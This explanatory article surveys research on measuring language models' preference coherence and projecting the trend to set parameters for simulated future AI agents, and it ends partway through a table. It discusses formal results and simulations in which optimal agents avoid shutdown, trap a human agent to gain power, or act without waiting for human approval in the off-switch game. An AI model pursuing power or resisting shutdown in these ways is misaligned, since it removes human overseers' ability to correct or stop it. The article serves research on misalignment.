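# Projecting trends in AI preference coherence to set the parameters of simulated future AI systems

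## Why would a simulation need a forecast of preference coherence?

AI misalignment is the possibility that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Researchers who study it worry most about systems that do not exist yet, so many use simulations and mathematical models. A typical model contains a simulated agent, a program that makes decisions and represents an AI system. The researcher gives the agent a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. At each step the agent calculates which action leads to the highest utility on average and takes it.

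Real language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, do not make perfectly consistent choices. Preference coherence is the degree to which a system's choices fit together as if they came from one stable ranking of outcomes. Researchers can measure it in existing models and look for a trend across them. In principle, they can then extend the trend to future systems and build simulated agents with the predicted coherence.

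### Agents that always take the best action

Much of the formal work on misalignment concerns power-seeking. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) studied agents that move between a finite number of states and collect a reward in each. They defined a state's power, roughly, as how well an agent starting there could do on average across many possible reward functions. They proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. Shutdown closes off options, so optimal agents tend to avoid it, but the theorem doesn't cover agents that act suboptimally.

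In *Instrumental convergence*, Harris and simonsdsuo (2022) computed power for two such agents, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI, in a seven-by-seven maze with 31 open cells. The human agent first learned its best behaviour alone, and the AI agent then learned its best response to that behaviour. Harris and simonsdsuo drew rewards at random between 0 and 1 and chose the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. At a discount factor of 0.1, a reward two steps away counts for a hundredth of an immediate one, while at 0.99 a reward a hundred steps away still counts for more than a third.

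That choice changed the result. When Harris and simonsdsuo forbade the agents to share a cell, conflict fell between short-sighted agents (the correlation between the two agents' power went from −0.54 to −0.45) but rose between far-sighted ones (from −0.32 to −0.45). The far-sighted AI agent had the most power where it could trap the human agent in a dead-end corridor, and signs of this tactic appeared abruptly somewhere above a discount factor of 0.9. The discount factor doesn't measure coherence, but this case shows how much a simulation's result can depend on one number that nobody took from a real system.

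*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that can act at once, propose its action and wait for a human's verdict, or switch itself off. The action is worth U to the human, and switching off is worth 0. The robot does not know U, so the model gives it a belief about U in the form of a bell curve with a set mean and spread. If the human judges perfectly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, because she blocks the action exactly when U is negative. To allow for human mistakes, the model has her permit the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where β = 0 means perfect judgement and a very large β means a coin toss. The robot has no such noise parameter and always takes the action with the highest expected value. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reworks the model and again puts the decision noise on the human's side.

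Models of competition between AI developers are a looser fit, since their players are companies and mostly follow short fixed strategies. Their parameters are also chosen by hand. *To regulate or not* (2019) sets the cost of safety precautions at 1 per round, the market benefit at 6, the speed of unsafe teams at 1.5 times that of safe ones and the final prize at 10,000. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play a related race with a benefit of 4 and a prize of 100. The language models shared no common strategy, and they differed in ways that a coded strategy mostly doesn't capture. Some with similar overall rates of unsafe play responded differently to risk and to their rivals, and a model could recall the rules well but calculate expected payoffs poorly.

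### The objection to perfect maximizers

Trained models are not perfect maximizers, and some researchers who use maximizer models acknowledge this. Turner and colleagues grant that even superhuman learned behaviour is rarely optimal in complex environments. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, bases a general theory of power-seeking on agents that maximize expected utility, and calls this "undeniably a substantive assumption". Tarsney is sceptical of the common defence that an agent who departs from the assumption exposes itself to sure losses, which training would penalize until the departures disappeared.

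Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) support this objection with data in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They argue that a language model is not an optimizer before reinforcement learning, and that developers have to train it to act like one. They asked models the same questions many times and split the errors into a consistent part and a random part. The random share grew as models reasoned for longer. As model size increased, it fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the rise was noisy. Their measure needs a right answer, so it doesn't measure preference coherence, but the results make it hard to assume that a more capable system must be more consistent. Buchanan and Foster (2026) make the related point in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that a model can reason well and still make choices that reveal no stable preference.

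*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proved that power-seeking tendencies do not require optimal agents. Roughly, the agent's behavior only has to change when its target changes, and many imperfect decision rules meet that condition. So the qualitative conclusion may well hold despite the objection. But a simulation usually reports quantities, such as how often an agent disables its off switch, and those depend on how closely the agent's choices follow its utilities.

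The natural remedy is to use measurements to set how close a simulated agent comes to perfect rationality. *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) suggests modelling an agent's action as the perfectly rational one plus a random deviation, and using measurements to limit that deviation. It lists simulations of markets and cities as a use. To simulate today's systems, a researcher could even use the language model itself instead of a coded agent, as Pham and colleagues did. Neither method works for a system that nobody has built. A forecast for such a system is conceivable because *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that coherence rises with scale.

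### Preferences, cycles and utility functions

A preference here means that a system ranks one outcome above another or is indifferent between them. It implies nothing about whether the system has feelings. Preferences are complete if the system has one for every pair of outcomes, and transitive if a system that prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. Mazeika and colleagues call preferences with both properties coherent. For a finite set of outcomes, coherent preferences can always be represented by a utility function U, where U(x) is greater than U(y) exactly when the system prefers x to y.

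Suppose a model chooses between each pair of four gifts: a piano, a bicycle, a lamp and a parrot. If it picks the piano over everything else, the bicycle over the lamp and the parrot, and the lamp over the parrot, then all six choices fit one ranking. Utilities of 4, 3, 2 and 1 represent that ranking, and so do 100, 7, 3 and 0, because only the order matters so far. Now suppose the model picks the parrot over the bicycle but makes the other five choices as before. Its choices among the bicycle, lamp and parrot then form a cycle, which no utility function can represent, because it would require U(bicycle) > U(lamp) > U(parrot) > U(bicycle). Two of the eight possible patterns of choice among three options are cycles, so a system that tossed a fair coin for every pair would produce cycles in a quarter of triples on average.

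Researchers use forced-choice questions to find out what a model prefers. Mazeika and colleagues described two states of the world, labelled A and B, asked the model which it would prefer, and told it to reply with only the letter. Their 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so they gave each model only the most informative comparisons. They also asked each question in both orders, so that a model that always answers "A" would choose each option half the time and be recorded as indifferent. This precaution is useful because option order can affect the results. Buchanan and Foster found that moving an option to another place in the menu can change the value a model assigns to it.

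Repeated questions often get different answers, so the data are probabilities of choice, and researchers fit them with a random utility model. Such a model gives each option a utility plus random noise and assumes that the option with the higher draw wins. In the version that goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, the utility of x follows a bell curve with mean μx and standard deviation σx. The probability of choosing x over y is

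P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy)/√(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Let the piano have mean utility 1.0 and the bicycle 0.4, each with standard deviation 0.5. The difference is 0.6, the square root is about 0.71, their ratio is about 0.85, and Φ(0.85) is about 0.80. The model should pick the piano four times in five.

The Bradley–Terry model expresses the same idea with a logistic curve:

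P(x over y) = 1/(1 + exp(−λ(ux − uy))).

The standard form has λ = 1. Writing λ out is useful because it is the choice precision, which measures how closely choices follow utility differences. With utilities 1.0 and 0.4, the probability of choosing the piano is 0.65 at λ = 1, 0.80 at λ = 2.33 (as in the Thurstone example), and 0.998 at λ = 10. At λ = 0, both options are equally likely. Buchanan and Foster show that the logistic form is exact for a language model that answers with a single token (a word or piece of a word). The network gives every possible token a score. These scores act as utilities, and the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks among tokens, acts as 1/λ. Some of the noise in a model's answers therefore comes from a setting that the experimenter can change.

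Neither formula can account for every kind of inconsistency. In both, if x beats y more than half the time and y beats z more than half the time, then x must beat z more than half the time. Noise can produce an occasional cycle, in which the model picks x over y, y over z, and z over x. But if a model repeats the same cycle nine times in ten, neither formula will fit its choices well whatever utilities the researcher tries, and that poor fit is itself a sign of low coherence.

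Choice precision would matter in the off-switch game. In an example where the human has perfect judgement, the robot's belief about U, the value of its action to the human, has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Waiting for the human's decision is worth about 0.40, while acting at once and switching itself off are each worth 0, so a maximizer always waits. A less precise robot might choose among the three with probabilities proportional to exp(λ × value), where λ is its choice precision. With the same beliefs and goals, it would act at once about 11% of the time at λ = 5 and about 0.03% of the time at λ = 20.

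### From measurements to agent settings

A trend in preference coherence could be plotted against model scale, meaning the number of adjustable parameters in a model or, more broadly, the data and computation used to train it. It could also be plotted against a capability index, a single score that combines a model's results on several benchmarks, which is useful when a developer does not publish the model's size. Post-training, which covers all the training after a model has learned to predict text, complicates both options because it can alter preferences directly. For example, Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned an open model to hold attitudes to risk that they had chosen in advance.

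The whole procedure then has four steps:

1. Measure. Put the same forced-choice questions to many models and compute a coherence score for each. The score might be the cycle rate, the share of sampled triples on which the choices go in a circle, or the utility-fit accuracy, the share of held-out choices that a utility function fitted to the other choices predicts correctly.
2. Fit. Plot the scores against scale or a capability index and find a curve that describes them.
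3. Project. Extend the curve to the future system of interest, with a range of error around the result.
4. Convert. Turn the projected score into a setting of the simulated agent, such as its choice precision.

As of December 2026, no published simulation appears to have done all four, though several works do some of them. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) takes utility functions from language models' judgements of films and ethical cases, and also simulates competition among misaligned AI agents, but it doesn't project to later models. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) fits a model of an AI race to the observed choices of human players, not AI systems.

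*Test-Time Compute Games* (2026) also uses human data, setting the precision of its simulated users from behavioural studies. In those studies, human precision falls between 4 and 16 when utilities run from 0 to 1. The simulated users' values are around 0.005 dollars, so the equivalent range is 800 to 3,200, and the simulation uses 1,000. Precision depends on the scale of the utilities, so a precision projected for future AI systems would need the same conversion.

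*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) estimates language models' precision from their play in games. In one game, the estimates ranged from 0.53 for Claude Haiku to 1.11 for GPT-4o-mini, both old models by now. In another, the models that gave real answers had estimates below 0.002, so an estimate from one setting can be useless in another. The audit also withdrew an earlier estimate of 1.10 for Kimi K2, because 1,498 of the model's 1,920 recorded moves in the second game were empty replies that the software had logged as defections. The estimate therefore reflected the software's default.

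## What trends have been measured across models?

The claim that preference coherence rises with scale comes from a February 2025 preprint by Mazeika and colleagues, later presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Other researchers have tested parts of the claim with different models and kinds of choice. Most found a trend in the same direction, but its strength depends a good deal on which models they compared and which options they offered.

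### Choices among 500 outcomes

The 500 outcomes in the original study are short sentences about things that might happen. Some are gifts or jobs, such as a kayak or a post as a fry cook at McDonald's. Others are world events, such as a 10% fall in global poverty or an asteroid impact. Mazeika and colleagues put their forced-choice questions to 18 open models, whose weights anyone can download, and 5 proprietary ones, though the paper's appendix lists 28 open models. The open models range from half a billion to 405 billion parameters. All of the models had gone through post-training and came out before 2025.

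To find the most informative pairs, the researchers began with a random set in which every outcome appeared equally often, asked each question ten times, and fitted Thurstone's model to the answers. They then picked a batch of the remaining pairs whose outcomes had similar fitted utilities and had appeared in few comparisons, asked about those, refitted the model, and repeated the process. This gives a more accurate utility function than the same number of random questions would. It also overrepresents close calls, where a model's answers are most likely to vary, so the scores are probably not comparable with scores from randomly drawn pairs.

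Mazeika and colleagues plotted their results against accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. As MMLU accuracy rose, models expressed their preferences with more confidence, meaning that their answers leaned further towards one outcome after averaging over both orders of presentation. Confidence alone doesn't establish coherence, because a model that gave a fixed but arbitrary answer to every pair would be perfectly confident and still produce many cycles. So they also sampled triples at random and measured the cycle rate, which fell steeply with capability and was below 1% for the largest models. Utility-fit accuracy rose steadily over the same range.

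Averaging over both orders affects what the confidence score means. Asked to choose between a car and $3,000, GPT-4o picked "A" whichever option came first. It always took the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the constant "A" as a way to express indifference when the question doesn't allow it. In support, they found that utility functions fit many models' choices much better after averaging. Larger models picked the same letter in both orders less often, which partly explains their higher confidence scores.

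A stricter test is whether a model has the expected-utility property, meaning that its utility for a lottery equals the average utility of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. If a piano has utility 4 and a lamp has utility 2, a ticket with an even chance of each should have utility 3. The test is stricter because it depends on the size of the utilities as well as their order. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' utilities for lotteries came closer to this average as capability rose. The same happened with implicit lotteries, where the model has to supply the probabilities itself. For example, its utility for a Democratic victory in the 2028 US presidential election should equal the average of its utilities for victories by individual Democratic candidates, weighted by their chances.

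For implicit lotteries, the correlation between the error and MMLU accuracy was −0.68. A linear fit on MMLU accuracy therefore explains a little under half of the variation in error among models (r² = 0.46), and a projection has to include the unexplained variation in its uncertainty.

To study planning, Mazeika and colleagues built 20 small scenarios in which a starting situation leads to a good or bad ending with known probabilities. The more capable the model, the more closely the utility it assigned to a starting situation reflected the likely endings. This pattern disappeared when they replaced the realistic probabilities with absurd ones, such as hard work making a promotion less likely. More capable models also named their highest-utility option more often when answering open-ended questions.

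Mazeika and colleagues tested how models value delayed money by offering them $1,000 immediately or a different sum after 1 to 60 months. They excluded models whose answers showed no consistent pattern. Among the rest, exponential curves fitted the choices of more capable models less well, and hyperbolic curves fitted them better. A constant discount factor, like the one in the maze simulations, produces an exponential curve. A hyperbolic discounter may prefer $1,100 in 13 months to $1,000 in 12, then change their mind once the 12 months have passed. Such choices can fit one ranking at any given moment and still conflict over time. A simulated agent with a constant discount factor never reverses its preferences in this way, so this evidence suggests it may resemble capable models less than it resembles weak ones.

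### How far the result depends on the question

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the fitted utilities changed when they altered the question in ways that should not matter. They translated it into six other languages, added typing errors and odd capitalization, and rephrased it. They also replaced the labels "A" and "B" with others such as "Red" and "Blue", and placed the question after long passages of software-engineering text. Utilities from the different versions correlated strongly, while randomly generated utilities did not. Changing the sampling temperature hardly affected the average utilities (correlations above 0.99).

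These checks covered only GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, two of the more capable models in the sample, but the trend also depends on the less capable ones. If the question format confuses a small model, its answers will look incoherent for reasons that have little to do with preferences, and a check on GPT-4o can't rule that out. The checks also compare utilities, so they don't show whether the cycle rate would fall equally fast in Korean or with other labels.

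A more basic worry is that a choice between a kayak and a cloud storage account has no consequences for the model. People's stated preferences often differ from what they choose when the choice is real, so in *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) required models to carry out the task they picked. They tested 20 models from 10 providers. Many of these models score near the top of MMLU, so the researchers measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index instead, on which the sample runs from 12 (Llama 3.1 8B) to 57 (GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro).

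In one experiment, each model chose between two questions and then answered its choice. Most of the questions came from Quora. There were ten kinds with 20 questions each, including troubleshooting, relationship advice and ethical judgements. The tenth kind was synthetic questions designed to elicit what models write when they can write anything. Wang and colleagues matched each question with one from every other kind, which gave 900 pairs and 2,400 triples. Another experiment used GDPval, OpenAI's collection of realistic work tasks from 44 occupations. The researchers took 180 tasks from nine sectors of the economy, which gave 720 pairs and 1,680 triples. The model named its choice and began the work. The software stopped it after 300 tokens, but the model had no advance information about this limit.

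On the Quora questions, the logarithm of the cycle rate had a correlation of −0.67 with capability. On this log scale, a given gain in capability corresponds to a percentage fall in the cycle rate rather than a fall of a fixed number of points. Preference strength, the average distance of the fitted choice probabilities from 50–50, had a correlation of 0.51 with capability on Quora questions and 0.55 on GDPval tasks. The cycle rate also fell on GDPval tasks, though weaker models' tendency to favour one position may account for part of the fall.

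These correlations are only moderately precise. If the 20 models were independent draws, the 95% confidence intervals would be about −0.86 to −0.32 for the correlation of −0.67 and 0.09 to 0.78 for the correlation of 0.51. Several of the models come from the same developers and share much of their training, so the uncertainty is probably larger.

Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis with six other measures in place of the Intelligence Index: two versions of a leaderboard based on human votes, the Epoch Capabilities Index, accuracy on a test of graduate-level science, a coding index, and release date. All six correlated negatively with the cycle rate, from −0.64 to −0.82 on Quora questions and from −0.41 to −0.63 on GDPval tasks. They correlated positively with preference strength, from 0.53 to 0.84. The strongest correlations come from the science test and the Epoch index, which cover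 only 15 and 16 of the models.

The trend doesn't depend on one developer's choice of benchmarks. But the six measures largely rank the models in the same order, so they don't count as six separate confirmations. Release date also predicts the Quora cycle rate about as well as the Intelligence Index does (−0.69 against −0.67), so the data can't distinguish a trend in capability from a trend in whatever else has changed about language models over the same period. For example, the six models with the lowest scores all answered without a separate reasoning stage, while the six with the highest scores all had one available.

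Both studies also found that models have similar preferences. In the sample of Mazeika and colleagues, models' utilities became more alike as capability rose. Wang and colleagues compared how each pair of models ranked the ten kinds of question and how they ranked sectors of the economy. The median rank correlation was 0.79 for the kinds of question and 0.53 for the sectors. A researcher who simulates several AI agents and draws each agent's utility function independently will therefore probably make the agents more different than real models are.

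### Larger and smaller versions of the same model

The correlations so far compare models that differ in training data, age and post-training as well as size. Mazeika and colleagues sampled several model families, including seven sizes of Qwen2.5, but reported the trend across all models together. Comparing sizes within one family removes some of the other differences.

*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) tested whether ten Llama models of 7 to 70 billion parameters made transitive choices. Half were base models, which have only learned to predict text, and half were the chat or instruct versions made from them. The questions came from experiments on people, some of which go back to the psychologist Amos Tversky in 1969. A typical set has five gambles, ranging from a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11/24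 chance of winning $4.00. Neighbouring gambles have such similar odds that people are tempted to choose the larger prize. The odds of the first and last gambles differ enough that people choose the one with better odds instead, which creates a cycle.

Song and colleagues collected 60,000 choices and tested them against two definitions of transitivity for choosers who don't always give the same answer. The first requires majority choices to be transitive, as they always are in the Thurstone and Bradley–Terry models. Under the second, the model draws a complete ranking at random before each choice, and every ranking it might draw is transitive. This implies that

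P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

A test counted as a violation of transitivity when the choices favoured an unrestricted model over the transitive one by more than about three to one. Only 11 of 600 tests met this threshold, all of them in chat or instruct versions and 7 of them in Llama 3 8B Instruct. This is too few to establish any trend with model size.

This is consistent with the high cycle rates that Mazeika and colleagues found in small models if those models are mostly noisy and seldom have stable circular preferences. In that case, a random utility model with low choice precision would describe them reasonably well. Song and colleagues' two tests detect only cycles that a model repeats, while the cycle rate also counts cycles that come from noise. A model that chose at random in every pair would pass both tests, because all its choice probabilities would be one half.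 So would a model that always picked the first gamble, since Song and colleagues combined the two presentation orders.

The transitivity scores in the study by Buchanan and Foster support the same conclusion. They asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios, each with a stated average return and level of risk. For triples in which the first two choices imply a ranking, they recorded how often the third choice agreed with it. Random choices would agree half the time. For open models, they read the choice probabilities from the network, so sampling noise did not affect the result. Eleven of the models scored between 0.957 and 1.000, and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857.

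That sample includes two pairs of models that differ only in size. The score rose from 0.957 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.983 for Qwen 3 14B, and from 0.994 for Llama 3.1 8B to 1.000 for Llama 3.1 70B. Gemma 4 31B scored slightly lower than Gemma 2 9B (0.968 against 0.986), although it is newer and larger. These differences are too small and too close to the top of the scale to establish a trend.

Choice precision, which can be estimated from the same experiment, is a better candidate. Buchanan and Foster estimated how strongly each model's choices respond to differences in utility, which is its choice precision when the temperature is 1. Per percentage point of return, precision was 0.311 for the smaller Qwen model and 0.632 for the larger one. For the two Llama models it was 0.039 and 0.162. If one portfolio is better than another by the equivalent of five percentage points of return, the logistic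 formula implies that the smaller Llama model would choose it about 55% of the time and the larger one about 69%. For the Qwen models the figures are about 83% and 96%. Two pairs of models are very little evidence, but choice precision is the quantity needed to simulate an agent, and it can change far more than the transitivity scores can.

Larger models did not score higher on every measure. Adding a third portfolio that is plainly worse than the other two should not change the odds of choosing one of those two over the other. Buchanan and Foster score this from 0 to 1, with 1 for unchanged odds. The larger model scored lower in both pairs, with 0.322 against 0.644 for Qwen and 0.763 against 0.920 for Llama. This may be partly because the score penalizes any shift in the logarithm of the odds, and a model with weak preferences has small log-odds to begin with.

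Parameter count is a poor guide to preference strength when comparing models from different families. In *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) measured preference strength on 500 items, on a scale from 0, where every choice is a coin toss, to 100, where the model is certain about every pair. Llama 3.3 70B scored 84.8. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a newer model with 284 billion parameters, scored 67.7, only slightly above Qwen3 14B at 65.3. DeepSeek's model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so its total overstates its effective size, but its lower score than Llama's still goes against a simple trend of preferences strengthening with scale.

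### Newer generations and expected values

*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) covers the longest series of models from a single developer, with 15 OpenAI models from five generations, GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, in up to three sizes per generation. Each model chose between a sure amount of an invented currency and a gamble with an even chance of 20 units or nothing. The sure amount varied from 5 to 15 units, and the researchers asked about each amount 50 times. They used the answers to estimate each model's certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the model values as much as the gamble.

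The experiment also measured how much the certainty equivalent varied between repeated runs and how far it moved when the format changed. The changes included reversing the order of the options, showing all the sure amounts together instead of separately, and asking the model to explain its thinking first. Because the experiment uses a single gamble, it can't detect preference cycles, but it does measure noise and sensitivity to presentation, both of which lower coherence scores in the other studies.

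Larger versions were steadier than smaller ones within each generation, and both kinds of variation mostly shrank from one generation to the next. Mikaelson and colleagues could not explain a few reversals among the smaller versions around GPT-5.4. The models all come from one product line, but OpenAI changed more than size between generations, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of scale.

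Over the same generations, the models became less averse to risk. The gamble is worth 10 units on average. Because the sure amounts rise in whole units, a model that accepts a sure 10 instead of the gamble but refuses a sure 9 has an estimated certainty equivalent of about 9.5, which the researchers count as neutral towards risk. Among the full-size models, the certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. It changed less steadily in the smaller versions. The mini version went from 7.23 in the GPT-4 generation to 10.02 in the next. By GPT-5.6, all three sizes were within half a unit of neutral.

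Mikaelson and colleagues think both trends occur because newer models more often calculate each option's expected value and choose the option with the larger one. The wording of a question doesn't change the result of the calculation, so choices based on it are stable. Results from the older models provide some evidence for this explanation. Those models came closer to neutral when they saw all the amounts together and when they reasoned before answering, both of which make the calculation easier.

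A further test, using realistic scenarios in which models avoided risk, complicates the explanation. When the prompt didn't specify how bad a low result would be, rewording it moved the certainty equivalent by 0.15 to 0.24 on a normalized scale. When a low result triggered a stated consequence, such as a bridge closing, rewording moved it by only 0.01 to 0.06, even though the models were far from maximizing expected value. Stability seems to come from following a single clear rule, of which expected value is the most common.

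In most of the leading models, the probability of choosing a gamble over a sure amount now drops from nearly 1 to nearly 0 within one step of the sure amount. Newer models may look almost perfectly consistent on gambles because they can calculate expected values. That can't be the whole explanation of the wider trend, because cycle rates also fell with capability on choices where nobody can calculate an expected value, such as those involving a kayak or a question about relationships. It is still unclear whether coherence on gambles carries over to choices without numbers, such as whether to accept a shutdown. Choice precision fitted to the gamble data would be extremely high, and a researcher who used that value for other kinds of decision would probably make the simulated agent too consistent.

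Claude Opus 5 is a recent and capable model, but it falls well outside the trend towards risk neutrality in the OpenAI series. Mikaelson and colleagues compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 on the same gamble. Its certainty equivalent varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.312 units, against 0.034 or less for the other three. Showing the sure amounts together instead of separately shifted Opus 5's certainty equivalent by 1.46 units and did not change the others'. Opus 5 was also strongly averse to risk in 6 of 13 realistic scenarios, where it gave reasons such as a pension fund's duty to teachers or the value of human oversight. Mikaelson and colleagues conclude that scaling does not inevitably lead to risk neutrality.

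Even the steadiest models became more cautious as the sums grew. As the average value of a gamble rose from $10 to $10 million, GPT-5.6 Sol went from neutral to giving up about 8% of that value to avoid the risk. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash went from about 5% to 15%. Two less capable models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of neutral. A coherent utility function can include more caution with larger sums, so this is not evidence of incoherence. But a risk-aversion setting measured at low stakes may be wrong for the high-stakes decisions that misalignment simulations usually model.

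### The trends side by side

| Study | Models | Horizontal axis | Measure | Direction and strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | 23 (appendix lists 33) | MMLU accuracy, all families together | Cycle rate | Falls steeply, to below 1% for the largest models |
| Mazeika and colleagues | 23 (appendix lists 33) | MMLU accuracy, all families together | Utility-fit accuracy | Rises steadily |
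| Mazeika and colleagues | 23 (appendix lists 33) | MMLU accuracy, all families together | Error in the expected-utility property, implicit lotteries | Falls, correlation −0.68 |
| Wang and colleagues | 20 | Artificial Analysis index, different products | Log cycle rate, Quora questions | Falls, correlation −0.67 |
| Wang and colleagues | 20 | Artificial Analysis index, different products | Preference strength | Rises, correlation 0.51 (Quora) and 0.55 (GDPval) |
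| Wang and colleagues | 15 to 20 | Six other measures, different products | Log cycle rate, GDPval tasks | Falls, correlations −0.41 to −0.63 |
| Song and colleagues | 10 | Parameter count, Llama 2 and 3 only | Violations of two transitivity models | 11 in 600 tests, too few to show a trend |
| Buchanan and Foster | 12, with two same-family pairs | Parameter count within each pair | Transitivity score | Rises slightly in both pairs, close to its limit |
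| Buchanan and Foster | 12, with two same-family pairs | Parameter count within each pair | Choice precision | Doubles for Qwen 3, quadruples for Llama 3.1 |
| Mikaelson and colleagues | 15 | Generation and size, OpenAI only | Variation in the certainty equivalent | Mostly falls with both |

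## Do different measures of coherence show the same trend?

The studies in the table above measured coherence in several ways, and most of the scores improved with capability. A researcher projecting coherence has to choose one of these measures, and the choice affects the forecast. Stricter tests find inconsistencies that the cycle rate misses, and one line of research reports that larger models sometimes make more random errors than smaller ones.

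### What the common scores capture

Four imaginary systems show how far the scores can diverge. The last two have utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for three options and choose by the Bradley–Terry formula. Confidence is how often, on average, a system picks its more frequent choice in a pair.

| System | Confidence | Cycle rate | Utility-fit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a fair coin for every choice | 50% | 25% | 50% |
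| Gives a fixed but arbitrary answer to every pair | 100% | 25% | about 50% |
| Follows one ranking, choice precision 1 | 78% | 12.7% | 78% |
| Follows the same ranking, choice precision 3 | 97% | 0.45% | 97% |

The second row shows why decisiveness is useful only alongside another score. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that larger models' confident preferences might be "merely random arrangements".

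The last two systems have identical utilities, but tripling the choice precision cuts the cycle rate by a factor of 28. A falling cycle rate may therefore mean only that a model's choices have become less noisy, not that its ranking has changed or become better organized.

The cycle rate is also a poor measure of the size of an inconsistency. If a researcher counts cycles among majority choices, a cycle with majorities of 51% counts as much as one with majorities of 99%. A triple with badly mismatched probabilities isn't counted at all if its majority choices don't form a cycle.

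The cycle rate also depends heavily on the options. It was below 1% for the largest models in the study by Mazeika and colleagues. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), where models judged which of two long answers to a question was better, it was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Inconsistencies were much more common in *Incoherent Values?* (2026), which tested models on better and worse versions of the same outcome. The average score for strictly correct ordering was 59.5%. A trend line should therefore only use cycle rates from the same set of options.

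Utility-fit accuracy has a similar weakness, because it depends on how close the utilities of the two options in each tested pair are. If a system has a choice precision of 1, a researcher who knows its utilities exactly can predict at best 95% of its choices between options whose utilities differ by 3, and 55% when they differ by 0.2. The same system can therefore look coherent or nearly random depending on which pairs the researcher holds out.

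This probably explains some of the modest accuracy reported in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (Jee and Shaw, 2026), which studied preferences among 200 films. Jee and Shaw asked eight models from four developers 20,000 questions each, concentrating on films with similar estimated strengths and on the top quarter of the ranking. A Bradley–Terry model predicted between 69% and 83% of held-out choices, which was 82% to 90% of the highest accuracy that each model's own consistency would allow. Such a ratio is easier to compare across studies than raw accuracy.

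The film rankings also depended on what the question asked for. Rankings from "prefer", "like more" and "closer to your taste" had average correlations of 0.84 to 0.88. When the researchers asked which film the model would recommend to a general audience, the correlation with the other rankings dropped to about 0.3. A model can reasonably rank films differently for those two purposes, but a coherence score describes its answers to only one kind of question, and a simulation may need its answers to another.

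### Strong stochastic transitivity

A stricter test uses the choice probabilities themselves. Suppose a model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. If the options lie on a single scale and the noise is the same everywhere, C is further below A than it is below B. The model should then pick A over C at least 80% of the time, and the Bradley–Terry formula predicts about 90%. This requirement is called strong stochastic transitivity:

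P(A over C) ≥ max[P(A over B), P(B over C)], whenever both probabilities on the right are at least 1/2.

The moderate version requires only the smaller of the two probabilities, which is 70% here, and the weak version requires only 50%. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) explains that the strong version should hold if choice probabilities depend only on the options' positions along one dimension. A model that picks A over C 75% of the time passes the moderate and weak tests and produces no cycle of majority choices, but it fails the strong test by 5 percentage points. If it picks A over C only 40% of the time, it fails the strong test by 40 points and also produces a cycle. Measuring the size of the shortfall therefore gives information that counting cycles does not.

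Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, measured this shortfall in seven open models. The models compared 50 items in each of four datasets. Two datasets asked questions with correct answers, namely which US city has more people and which isotope has the longer half-life. The other two asked which joke is funnier and which person a self-driving car should sacrifice, using dilemmas from the Moral Machine survey. Every pair appeared in both orders and with four versions of the prompt, and random letters labelled the options.

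Any finite sample will show some shortfall by chance, so the researchers estimated how much to expect from a model with a single ranking. They gave each item a score equal to its average win rate against all the others, then fitted a curve that converts the gap between two scores into a choice probability. The curve could take any shape as long as it never fell as the gap grew, so the test doesn't assume a logistic curve or a bell curve. They used this curve to simulate 1,000 datasets with the same number of questions, and compared the average shortfall in the real answers with the shortfall in the simulated ones.

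The real shortfall was larger in nearly all cases. Combining several prompts could produce that result artificially, so Chawla and colleagues repeated the test separately for each prompt and order. The real shortfall was still larger, by a statistically significant amount, in every combination of model and dataset that they report for this version. In one example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

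With this many questions, even a small violation can be statistically significant. The excess ranged from 0.02 to 9.2 percentage points per triple. The sample includes an older and a newer model from each of two families, which gives a rough idea of the trend. The table shows the median excess in percentage points with prompt and order fixed.

| Dataset | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen 2.5 14B | Qwen 3.6 35B |
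|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jokes | 2.8 | 1.1 | 3.8 | 1.7 |
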